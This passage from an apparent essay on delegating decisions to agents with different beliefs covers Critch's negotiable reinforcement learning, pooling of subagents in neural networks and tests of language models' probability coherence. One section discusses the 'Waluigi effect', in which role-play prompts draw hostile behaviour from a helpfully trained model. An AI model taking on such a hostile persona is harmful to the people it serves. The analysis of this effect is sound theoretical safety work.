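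### Agents who trust their evidence too much or too little

An unusual belief can also help when information is free, if the principal and the agent have different goals. In *Confidence and Organizations*, Espitia (2026) considers a principal and an agent who agree on how likely each state and each signal is, but may disagree on how much a signal reveals. An overconfident agent overestimates how much her signals reveal, and an underconfident agent underestimates it.

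In Espitia's numerical example, the principal's ideal decision θ is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent's ideal is 3 + θ/3, which is 3 or 6.33. The agent could be a manager who sets a subordinate's bonus and dislikes very low and very high awards. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own ideal. The agent sees a signal about θ that is right 80 per cent of the time.

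| Who decides | Decision after a low signal | Decision after a high signal | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, without the signal | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Well-calibrated agent | 3.67 | 5.67 | 20.11 |
| Agent who takes every signal as certain | 3 | 6.33 | 17.89 |
| Principal, if he could see the signal | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The well-calibrated agent responds too weakly to signals for the principal's purposes. Overconfidence partly corrects this, so the principal would choose the agent who treats every signal as certain.

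Espitia shows that if the agent's ideal decision varies more with the state than the principal's does, the principal is better off with an underconfident agent. For example, the director of a nuclear plant may want a risk manager who underreacts to signals, if the manager would otherwise take too few precautions when an accident seems unlikely. If the expected gap between the principal's and agent's ideal decisions is the same after every signal, the best agent is well calibrated.

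Even if the principal can appoint the agent whose belief suits him best, he may do better to decide himself. Delegation helps him only if the agent's use of the signal reduces his expected loss by more than her average bias increases it. An agent who ignores her signals can at best match the principal's own uninformed choice, so she never meets this condition. If the agent in the example wanted decisions 4 higher in both states, the overconfident agent would still be the best one to appoint, but the principal's expected loss would be 31.2, compared with 25 if he chose 5 himself.

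## Building one agent for principals with different beliefs

The agents discussed so far had their own beliefs, but principals who commission a machine together can choose the rule it will follow. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked which rule two principals should choose if they disagree about how the world works and want different things. His examples are a couple who buy a household robot and two nations that could share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. He hoped that an attractive bargain would make sharing more likely.

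Before the machine starts, the principals choose a policy that fixes what the machine will do after every possible sequence of observations. Each judges the policy by their own beliefs and utility function. Their models of the task can differ in everything except the actions available to the machine, the observations it might receive and the number of steps it will take. Critch assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs and no longer revises their own in response, much as the members of a syndicate do.

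### Why the weights move

The machine can pick between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities that the principals can reach form a convex set. Every efficient policy therefore maximises a weighted sum

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each principal's own probabilities.

Let h be what the machine has observed up to some moment, and let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that principal i gave to h in advance, given the machine's actions. Each principal's expected utility is an average over the possible sequences:

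Eᵢ[Uᵢ] = Σ Pᵢ(h) Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h].

What the machine does after observing h affects only the term for h. At that point it should therefore maximise

w₁P₁(h) E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h) E₂[U₂ | h].

Each principal's weight has been multiplied by the probability they gave to what the machine observed. The machine still uses each principal's own beliefs, updated on h, to judge what is good for that principal. Critch and Russell (*Servant of Many Masters*, 2017) point out that if the principals have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

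Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal weights, and the machine sees a venture succeed. Anna gave success a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.4, so their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. If the venture had failed, the weights would have been 1/4 for her and 3/4 for him. If three such ventures succeed, and both Anna and Ben considered them independent, she gave that outcome a probability of 0.512 and he gave it 0.064, so her weight becomes 8 times his.

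These weights can affect decisions unrelated to the venture. Suppose that after seeing the result, the machine buys either a boat, which is worth 3 to Anna and nothing to Ben, or a cabin, which is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Anna. It buys the boat after a success, because 2/3 × 3 is more than 1/3 × 4, and the cabin after a failure. Before the result, Anna expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from this policy and Ben expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the machine tossed a fair coin instead, Anna would expect only 1.5 and Ben only 2.

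We can also describe the machine as a single decision-maker who believes that either the world works as Anna thinks and her goals are right, or the world works as Ben thinks and his goals are right, but doesn't know which. To this decision-maker, a successful venture is evidence for Anna's goals as well as her beliefs. Critch admits that this mixes facts with values. He speculates that people who feel they have learned the answer to a moral question by observing the world may be doing something similar.

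### A machine with fixed weights

In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will see a cake and then either give all of it to one of them or give half to each. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

If the robot averages their beliefs and keeps fixed weights, the same division is best whatever the cake's colour, apart from ties, because nothing is uncertain once the robot has seen the cake. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and each principal then gets a utility of 20.

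If the weights shift and start equal, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 when the cake is red and 0.1 when it is green. The robot gives her the whole cake if it is red and gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this to the split. The robot follows the same policy whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

Critch proves that every fixed-weight robot is worse than the betting robot for at least one of the two principals, though not always for both. For example, if Alice's fixed weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake every time, which she prefers to the bet.

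The gain exists only because Alice and Bob disagree. Under any single belief about the colour, their combined expectation is 30 from the bet and 40 from the split, so the earlier doubts about side bets apply here too. The robot might even pay to see the colour, though neither principal needs to know it for any other purpose, just as Stiglitz and Wilson had to cut open their pillow.

### How much a principal can lose

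Over many observations, a small difference in accuracy can shift almost all the weight. Suppose that 60 of 100 ventures succeed, a rate exactly halfway between Anna's and Ben's predictions. Each success doubles Anna's weight relative to Ben's, and each failure triples Ben's relative to hers. Forty triplings have a larger effect than sixty doublings, so Ben ends up with 91 per cent of the weight.

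Economists had already found the same process in markets. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that whether a person keeps any consumption in the long run under an efficient allocation depends only on beliefs and on how heavily people discount the future, not on their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) works through a market of equally patient investors with logarithmic utility. After each event, the ratio of any two investors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that event. The logarithmic partners in the first section shared their wealth by the same rule. If one investor's beliefs are closer to the truth than everyone else's, that investor eventually owns nearly all the wealth, even if those beliefs are wrong.

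The figure of 91 per cent assumes that Anna and Ben never revise their estimates of the success rate. Suppose instead that they revise their predictions as results come in, as if each had already seen ten ventures, with eight successes for Anna and four for Ben. After the same 100 ventures, Anna has 42 per cent of the weight instead of 9 per cent, because the two soon make similar predictions and the weights almost stop moving. Principals risk losing everything only if they hold fixed opinions or rule out something that then happens.

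### A robot on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shortened the proof and added a small example in FrozenLake, a grid on which a simulated robot moves one square at a time towards a goal. One principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 chance of sending the robot to the wrong neighbouring square. A standard planning method computed an approximately optimal policy before the robot moved.

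In a world where every move worked, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each successful move reduced the second principal's relative weight by a fifth. After eight moves it had fallen to 17 per cent of its original value, and the robot turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so his weight fell to zero and the robot went to goal 2. If he had allowed even a 1 per cent chance of slipping, he would have kept about 5 per cent of the weight, assuming the two principals started with equal weights.

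Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see his prospects during each run. From each position the robot reached, they simulated 100 continuations, assuming the world worked as he believed. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. The first principal's expectations collapsed after the first slip. They warned that a principal in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation, but neither simulated principal could do so.

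In the experiments, which use a very simple setting, a machine built this way behaves as the theorem predicts. One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted in the published NIPS reviews that the robot can see its full situation in both principals' models, although the theorem also covers hidden states. The reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the robot plans from models it is given instead of learning from rewards.

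### What the machine can do that a syndicate cannot

The theory of syndicates applies only when the members can divide the payoff. Critch's theorem does not require this, so it also covers decisions about boats, cabins and national policies. It allows any utility functions, including ones that depend on the whole course of events, because it requires only efficiency. Its shifting weights serve the same purpose as Borch's condition in a syndicate.

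The principals therefore agree on much less than partners with exponential utility functions do. Even at the start, each would prefer a policy that gave them more weight, and they agree only that no other policy is better for both. Later, they may object to particular acts. For example, when the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather have half of it.

In an exponential syndicate, Anna receives money when an observation favours her beliefs, and the partners still agree about the next venture. The machine in Critch's model may have no money to move between the principals, so it can settle their bets only through its decisions. Whoever loses a bet will therefore dislike what the machine does next.

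The essay *Complete Class*, on the foundations of decision theory, compares Critch's rule with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and bet money on which policies will achieve them. Someone who bets badly under futarchy loses money but keeps an equal vote. Under Critch's rule, the principals bet their votes instead of money. Because each principal has only one weight, one who is wrong about the weather loses influence over every other decision too.

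### Choosing the weights and reporting beliefs

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch notes that a policy that ignores one principal completely is efficient, but nobody would expect two nations to sign it. Each principal must get at least what they could get alone, and the weights may not be enough to specify a bargain that achieves this. Suppose Alice could get 28 on her own. The betting policy gives her only 27. A policy that gives her all of a red cake and half of a green one is worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob. At a starting weight of 9/11 for Alice, the robot is indifferent between the two policies. A coin toss between them would give her 28 and Bob 22.5, but the weight alone does not require the robot to toss the coin. A commenter on *Complete Class* makes the general point that weights can rationalise a bargain after the fact without explaining how the parties reached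 it.

The principals must also state their beliefs, and a principal can gain by misstating them. The cake example shows this, although one NIPS reviewer thought that the rule eliminates cheating because it rewards a principal whose model predicts well. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports a probability of 0.5 for red when he believes it is 0.1. If the cake is red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake. If it is green, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.5, and Bob still gets all of it. By his true belief, Bob expects 29 instead of 27, while Alice's expectation falls to 18.

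Alice can do the same. The table gives each principal's expected utility by their true beliefs, with Alice's first.

| | Bob reports 0.1 for red (true) | Bob reports 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 0.9 for red (true) | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 0.5 | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each does better by reporting 0.5, whatever the other reports. If both do so, the robot always splits the cake, and they lose everything they stood to gain from the bet. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about a market in which traders may pretend to hold beliefs they do not. Pretending never benefits all of them and can make all of them worse off.

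Bob gains by understating his confidence, as the manager did in the section on fees. Critch lists getting principals to report honestly as an open problem, and adds that they might also exaggerate what they could get on their own. Another NIPS reviewer doubted that even people who wanted to be honest could state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

Another difficulty arises if one principal has seen evidence that the other has not, because the machine will reward the better-informed principal for predictions that the other would have matched with the same evidence. Critch suggests that the less informed principal might give up some weight in exchange for the information.

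### When the loser wants to leave

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob gets nothing by keeping to the policy. Even if he admits that he was wrong about the colour, his weight is not restored, so he will want to renegotiate if he can stop the robot. Critch and Russell expected that contracts would attract more principals if they made such bets explicit, provided that the principals would still uphold the contracts after the bets were settled. They left to future work the case in which principals keep some control over the machine.

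The cake example shows how much commitment can be worth. Suppose that either principal can switch the robot off after seeing the colour, and that each then gets something worth 10. Bob would switch it off rather than let Alice have all of a red cake. The robot can prevent this by tossing a coin between giving her the whole cake and splitting it equally, provided that he has to decide before the toss. He then expects 10 from a red cake and she expects 25, with the roles reversed for a green one. Before seeing the colour, each expects 23.5 from this policy. If they can also switch the robot off after the toss, it has to split the cake equally, and each gets 20. If they could commit to never switching it off, each would expect 27.

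Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, study this kind of limit in an economy whose members hold different beliefs. They consider only allocations in which nobody would ever prefer to leave and live permanently on their own income. The welfare weights still change as events unfold, but a person with persistently wrong beliefs no longer loses everything, because the others must keep giving them enough to stay. Principals could write a similar minimum into a machine's policy. They would expect less from the policy at the start, but a principal who lost out would have less reason to shut the machine down.

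It is less clear whether they should protect the loser when nobody can leave. In the discussion under *Complete Class*, the essay's author gives a libertarian reason not to: people are entitled to bet away their own influence and will look for ways around a rule that stops them. Returning influence to those who have lost it would also weaken everyone's incentive to form careful beliefs. But the author also notes that a person who gets no cooperation from the system has no reason to cooperate in return. This seems the stronger consideration for two nations, because real principals can usually obstruct a machine in ways the model leaves out. Some principals may also refuse the bet from the start because, as one NIPS reviewer remarked, people often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

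## Unanimous gains from pooling beliefs inside a neural network

Critch's machine keeps its principals' beliefs separate and shifts weight between them. A trained neural network has no such principals, but one can try to describe its output as a pool of its smaller parts' outputs. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treat such parts as agents and ask when pooling benefits all of them.

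A language model reads a text and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. It computes a score for each token, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, a step called softmax. If several parts of the network each add something to the logits, their exponentials multiply. The model's distribution P is then a logarithmic pool of the parts' distributions Pᵢ:

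P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ,

where o is an outcome, the weights βᵢ sum to one, and Z rescales the result. Exponential partners use the same pool because of their risk tolerances and side bets, but here it comes from the way a network turns scores into probabilities. Lee and colleagues also derive it as the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖Pᵢ). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Pᵢ) under P, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

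### Welfare as a log score

In the model, the utility of an outcome to agent i is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave it. Lee and colleagues take this from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it seeks to bring about. For example, an agent with a preference for cats gives a high probability to the sight of itself petting one. The agent's change in welfare from joining the pool is

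Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

Both terms use the same utility function, but the pool produces the outcomes in the first term and the agent's own distribution produces them in the second. Pooling is strictly unanimous if Δᵢ is positive for every agent.

Suppose two agents with equal weights assign the probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.90, 0.04, 0.06) to three outcomes. Their pool is about (0.902, 0.049, 0.049). With natural logarithms, each agent's expected log score is −0.3924 under its own distribution and −0.3911 under the pool, so both gain about 0.0012.

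### Why two outcomes are not enough

With two outcomes, let xᵢ be the probability that agent i gives the first, and let x be the pooled probability. The welfare change is then

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

An agent that assigns the first outcome a probability above one half gains if the pooled probability is higher still. But the pooled probability lies between the two agents' probabilities. If both are on the same side of one half, the agent whose probability is further from one half loses. If they are on opposite sides, both agents lose.

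For example, Anna's probability of 0.8 and Ben's of 0.4 pool to 0.62. By this measure, she loses 0.25 and he loses 0.09. But the exponential contract, which uses the same pooled probability, left both better off by their own beliefs.

The impossibility depends on how welfare is defined. Lee and colleagues first prove a result in which an agent's welfare can differ from its log score. Suppose one agent gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but values only the second, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9 but values only the first. The pool gives each outcome 0.5, so each agent gets the outcome it values half the time, up from a tenth under its own probabilities.

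### Why a linear pool always hurts someone

The welfare change can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier. An agent therefore gains only if the pool is less uncertain than the agent's own distribution by more than the divergence between them.

If its members differ, a linear pool is more uncertain than they are on average. The weighted average of the entropy differences is then negative, and the divergences lower it further. The average welfare change is therefore negative, so at least one agent loses, however many outcomes there are. In the example, the linear pool is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each agent loses about 0.004.

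Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a lottery in which a randomly chosen agent determines the outcome. An agent may do very badly if the chosen one has opposite preferences.

### Why disagreement about unlikely outcomes helps

A logarithmic pool can be less uncertain than its members. The geometric average of two different numbers is below their arithmetic average, so pooling shifts probability from outcomes on which the agents disagree to those on which they agree. In the example, this moves 0.0018 of probability to the first outcome, which raises the first agent's expected log score by 0.0049 because its log score is much higher there. Pooling also moves 0.0091 from the first agent's second choice to its third, but this lowers its expected log score by only 0.0037 because the two have similar log scores.

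The table shows how this works for other pairs with equal weights.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's welfare, alone and pooled | Second agent's welfare, alone and pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 | −0.392, −0.391 | −0.392, −0.391 |
| 0.899, 0.1, 0.001 | 0.899, 0.001, 0.1 | −0.333, −0.204 | −0.333, −0.204 |
| 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.60, 0.16, 0.24 | −0.942, −0.953 | −0.942, −0.953 |
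| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.394, −0.518 | −0.639, −0.520 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.90, 0.04 | −0.392, −1.599 | −0.392, −1.599 |

Both agents gain in only the first two pairs. If two agents give the first outcome the same probability, but each thinks a different one of two other outcomes is slightly more likely, both gain only when the shared probability is above about 0.84. If each almost rules out the one the other thinks more likely, a shared probability above one half is enough.

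The agents must also be almost equally confident. In the first pair, the first agent would lose from pooling if the second agent's probability for the first outcome fell by more than about 0.001. This is why most pairs of similar agents don't both gain from pooling. Lee and colleagues prove that when every agent is close to the pool, the weighted gains and losses cancel to a first approximation. Agents that are more confident than the pool lose, and less confident ones gain.

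They conclude that slightly altering copies of an agent cannot produce unanimity. But their theorem has an exception for agents whose first-order gains and losses are all zero, and some near-copies meet this condition. For example, the agents (0.90, 0.051, 0.049) and (0.90, 0.049, 0.051) both gain, though only by about 0.00001.

The second pair in the table follows the paper's general construction. Each of n agents has a private outcome, to which it assigns a small probability ε. It assigns εⁿ⁺¹ to each other agent's private outcome and the remaining probability to one shared outcome. With equal weights, the pool assigns only about εⁿ to each private outcome. As ε shrinks, the fall in uncertainty becomes much larger than the divergence, and every agent gains. The construction also works for unequal weights.

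The construction needs n + 1 outcomes. With only three outcomes and more than two agents, one can instead split the agents into two camps and give everyone in a camp the same distribution.

For some groups, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. If each of n agents is nearly certain of a different outcome, the pool must give at least one of those outcomes a probability of 1/n or less, and the agent who favours it loses heavily. There is also no agent who can gain from a pool that gives all outcomes the same probability.

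These conditions are demanding partly because they compare each agent's welfare under pooling with its welfare when it controls the output alone, and the two agents cannot both have sole control. If a fair coin toss would otherwise decide which agent controls the output, both agents in the table's third pair would prefer the logarithmic pool, since each has an expected welfare of −0.953 under the pool and −0.958 under the coin toss.

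The exponential contract makes the agents agree about what the pool should do, but a unanimous gain of this kind does not. In the first pair, the agents still rank the second and third outcomes in opposite orders.

### One output, many possible sets of agents

One cannot tell from a network's output which agents it contains. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution P with no zero probabilities can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different agents, with almost any weights. For two equally weighted agents, one can choose the second agent's distribution P₂ freely and make the first agent's proportional to P²/P₂.

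Knowing the parts of the network would not be enough to determine the agents or their welfare. Suppose two parts add a and b to the logits. If we give them equal weights, the agents' distributions are proportional to e^(2a) and e^(2b), because the pool halves each logarithm. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, they are proportional to e^(4a) and e^(4b/3). The model's output is the same, but the agents and their welfare are different. A network also may not divide in this way. Lee and colleagues cite methods that split a network's parameters into a sum of simpler components, but in a non-linear network, adding parameters does not generally add logits.

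Unanimity also depends on how finely the agents are divided. Replacing an agent with two subagents that pool to the same distribution does not change the overall pool. But if one subagent gives almost no probability to an outcome that the pool sometimes produces, its expected log score can be arbitrarily low. The original agent can therefore gain while one of its subagents loses. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person who fits in well with a group but whose desire to sleep conflicts with the group's work.

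They prove one form of stability. If a distribution can be divided into agents that all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it, though the agents may be slightly different.

### Does anything in a network have this welfare?

Developers first train a language model with the log score, adjusting its parameters to raise the average log probability of text in a large collection. That score applies to the model as a whole, and the text comes from outside the model. Ordinary training never computes the welfare measure, which gives each part its own score and takes its outcomes from the pool.

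The two measures can conflict. If outcomes come from a fixed body of text, a logarithmic pool's expected log score exceeds the weighted average of its members' scores by −log Z, even with only two outcomes. For Anna and Ben, −log Z is 0.092, which is also what the side bet alone was worth to each of them in the exponential example. In the average welfare change, the same 0.092 counts as a loss, because it is the weighted average of the divergences from the pool.

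The welfare measure also rewards certainty, because an agent's expected log score is highest when its most likely outcome always occurs. If the agent with probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) squared them and rescaled to get about (0.994, 0.004, 0.002), its welfare would rise from −0.39 to −0.12 without a partner. That gain is more than 200 times as large as its gain from pooling.

The unanimous gains depend on leaving entropy out of each agent's welfare. One could argue for including it, because softmax gives the distribution that maximises expected utility plus entropy, so an agent has a reason to keep its outputs varied. Welfare would then be −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is highest when the agent's own distribution produces the outcomes. No agent could then gain from pooling, even though the logarithmic pool is the best compromise by this measure.

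A high probability is also not generally a sign of a preference. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 may hope for sunshine. Treating probability as preference is more natural for a language model's next token, because the model produces the token itself. But the agents then differ in what they tend to write, which is not a disagreement about facts. The theorems therefore have little bearing on how to delegate between people with different beliefs.

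Lee and colleagues present unanimity as a condition for a stable composite agent. Unlike a syndicate member who expects to lose, a part of a network cannot refuse to join, and the paper gives no mechanism by which a negative Δᵢ would make the network less stable.

### Helpful and hostile personas

The paper applies its model to the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile behaviour from it, for instance by asking it to play a role. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues cite earlier reports of the effect and run no experiments. They assume that the language model is a pool of personas, including a helpful "Luigi", and that training changes the personas' weights while changing the language model's output only slightly.

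Their first theorem on personas is roughly that if Luigi's weight rises but the output barely changes, then either personas opposed to Luigi must gain weight or personas similar to Luigi must lose it to offset this.

Suppose a reply can be friendly or hostile. Luigi gives a friendly reply a probability of 0.8, Waluigi gives it 0.2, and a neutral persona gives it 0.5. Their weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the pooled probability is 0.5. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.3 and the pooled probability must stay at 0.5, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.3, and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.4. If the extra weight comes from Waluigi instead, the pooled probability rises to 0.57. If the model contained a second persona identical to Luigi, weight could move from one to the other without changing Waluigi's weight or the output.

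Lee and colleagues conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise in a special case where Waluigi is the only opposed persona, no other persona loses weight, and the output changes little enough. But this case cannot occur, because the weights sum to one. If Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose any, Waluigi must lose at least as much as Luigi gains. The general inequality is still valid, but it does not show that strengthening a helpful persona always strengthens a hostile one.

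The constraint on the output also needs justification. Developers often penalise a model during fine-tuning for moving far from its original distribution. This penalty limits how much the output changes, but it does not force developers to raise Luigi's weight so far that another persona has to offset it. Lee and colleagues also justify the constraint by the stability of unanimous groups, but the proof does not use unanimity.

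The second theorem on personas supports deliberately bringing out Waluigi, a hostile persona, and then suppressing it. In the model, training can change the output only along directions that come from the existing personas. For a small change of fixed size, the greatest reduction in harmful output depends on how closely these directions match the distinction between harmful and harmless outcomes. A hostile persona can add a direction that improves the match.

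For example, suppose 10 per cent of a model's outputs are harmful, and the limit on the size of the change is 0.1 (a divergence of about 0.005 from the original distribution). Training can reduce the harmful share by about 3 percentage points if the available directions perfectly match the distinction between harmful and harmless outputs, and by about 1.5 points if they capture only half of it.

Mathematically, any new direction that improves the match would help, even one from a helpful persona rather than a hostile one. If the existing directions already match the distinction perfectly, adding Waluigi does not help. The comparison gives both methods the same limit for the suppression step and leaves out the effort and risk of bringing out the hostile persona first. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the network's parameters directly, so it may reach directions that reweighting the existing personas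 cannot.

The version of *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 describes the persona analysis as a theoretical baseline and says that the personas need not correspond to identifiable circuits in a trained model. The conference's lay summary of the paper says only that strengthening an aligned persona "may force" an opposing one to emerge or grow stronger. To test this, researchers would need to identify personas and measure their weights without relying on the theory, and then check whether the hostile ones gain weight during training.

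## Whether learned systems meet the conditions

The earlier results assume that the agent has a belief, that the belief is worth following, that the agent's attitude to risk has a known form, and that a contract can influence its choices. Some also assume that these conditions hold for every decision the agent could face. The results do not depend on what a network contains. Researchers tested language models against several of these assumptions in 2025 and 2026.

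### Whether a model has one belief

The exponential side bet requires a probability that represents the agent's belief. With a language model, one can ask it for a probability or compute how likely it is to produce each possible answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the probabilities that models state are at least consistent with one another. Seven models received short sets of records, such as the past reports of a news source. In separate conversations, each model gave the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim in each of two cases, a careful source and a careless one. Suppose a model answers 0.5 for a careful source, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful, and 0.5 for the claim if it is careless. These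 answers imply a probability of 0.7 for the claim. If the model answers 0.6 when asked directly, a trader who can bet with it at its own odds is sure to profit. The trader buys a ticket from the model for 60 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then sells the model a set of bets on the source and the claim, with the same payoff, for 70 cents.

Potash measured these gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions came in three wordings, which helps separate variation due to phrasing from inconsistencies that persist in all three. The measure of persistent gaps weights large gaps more heavily, so it can exceed the average gap.

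| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

(The estimates of persistent gaps are rough. For Opus, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.14.)

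GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's gap and little of Gemini's. More reasoning did not improve coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

An agent with incoherent probabilities has no well-defined expected utility, so strictly the unanimity theorem does not apply to it. In practice, the effect on the pooled probability depends on the size of the gap. In an exponential syndicate, an error in one member's log-odds shifts the pooled log-odds in proportion to that member's share of the risk tolerance. If the model holds half the tolerance, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap moves a pooled probability of 0.50 to about 0.51. On the hardest claims, Haiku's average gap of 0.80 in log-odds would move it to 0.60. No standard correction would fix this,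 because most of the persistent gaps differ from item to item.

### Whether a model acts on the belief it states

A model could state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it chooses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this, which asks a model for a probability, then gives it the same case in a separate conversation and asks it to act. Suppose the model gives each of many ventures a 0.6 chance of success and accepts half of them. If 75 per cent of the accepted ventures succeed and 45 per cent of the refused ones would have succeeded, the model's choices use information that its stated probabilities leave out, and a side bet based on 0.6 would be wrong for both groups.

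In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a single hidden number that could explain all of a model's answers about a case. Nine models judged whether to test patients for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some answers and used it to predict the rest.

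For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse.

The weaker models also behaved differently depending on how the choice was framed. Three framings should lead to the same choice if only expected points matter: an instruction to act above a probability of one third, a rule that penalises a missed case twice as much as a false alarm, and a bet that wins two points or loses one. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet, while the strongest model mostly did not. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain this effect, which is an instance of Karni's problem of telling beliefs from utilities.

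A model's belief also depends on the run. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, start reasoning about the same case several times, and sampled several answers from each start. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the starts. A contract with "the model" may therefore use a belief that a particular run no longer holds. For the strongest models, assuming a single belief is a good approximation in cases like these, as long as one measures the belief in the run that will make the decision.

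### Accuracy that would justify deference

Deference requires the model's estimates to follow the facts as well as be consistent. Calibration, where 70 per cent of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen, is not enough. If 40 per cent of all ventures succeed, a model that gives every venture a probability of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but Ben can't use it to tell which ventures are more likely to succeed.

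Potash's questions have exact answers, so the last column of the table measures accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error is about four times its average gap. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.34 is about 8 percentage points, so a model can be consistent and still be some way from the right answer. Every model was almost exactly right when the records stated all the probabilities and the model only had to calculate. Consistency was worst on claims that combined several linked sub-claims and whose sources were described only in words such as "usually". Gemini's average gap was 0.64 on these claims, compared with 0.075 on fault diagnosis, which also used verbal descriptions.

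A principal can use the gap as a warning, because larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. Gemini's direct answer was off by 0.41 on average when its two answers differed by at most 0.1, and by 1.68 when they differed by more than 0.5. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Ben could ask for the probability both ways and keep the decision himself whenever the answers disagree. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, and neither answer is always the better one. In Gemini's inconsistent cases, the answer built from the parts was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

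Ben needs to compare the model's error with his own on the same question. If a model beat skilled human forecasters on average, that would be good evidence that its error is smaller than his on similar questions. But forecasting contests have to use questions whose answers become public, usually fairly soon. The shareholders in the earlier section disagreed most about an untested technology, and there is no record of forecasts to compare on questions like that.

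The theorem on total trust holds whatever the results of these tests, because it states what universal deference requires. If a model fails the requirement, Ben should not trust it with every decision, though he may still trust it with calculations.

### The shape of a model's attitude to risk

Unanimity between partners who disagree needs a risk tolerance that stays the same as wealth changes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the attitudes of twelve models by asking them to choose between two portfolios. The models saw each portfolio's expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

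μ − β(σ² + μ²),

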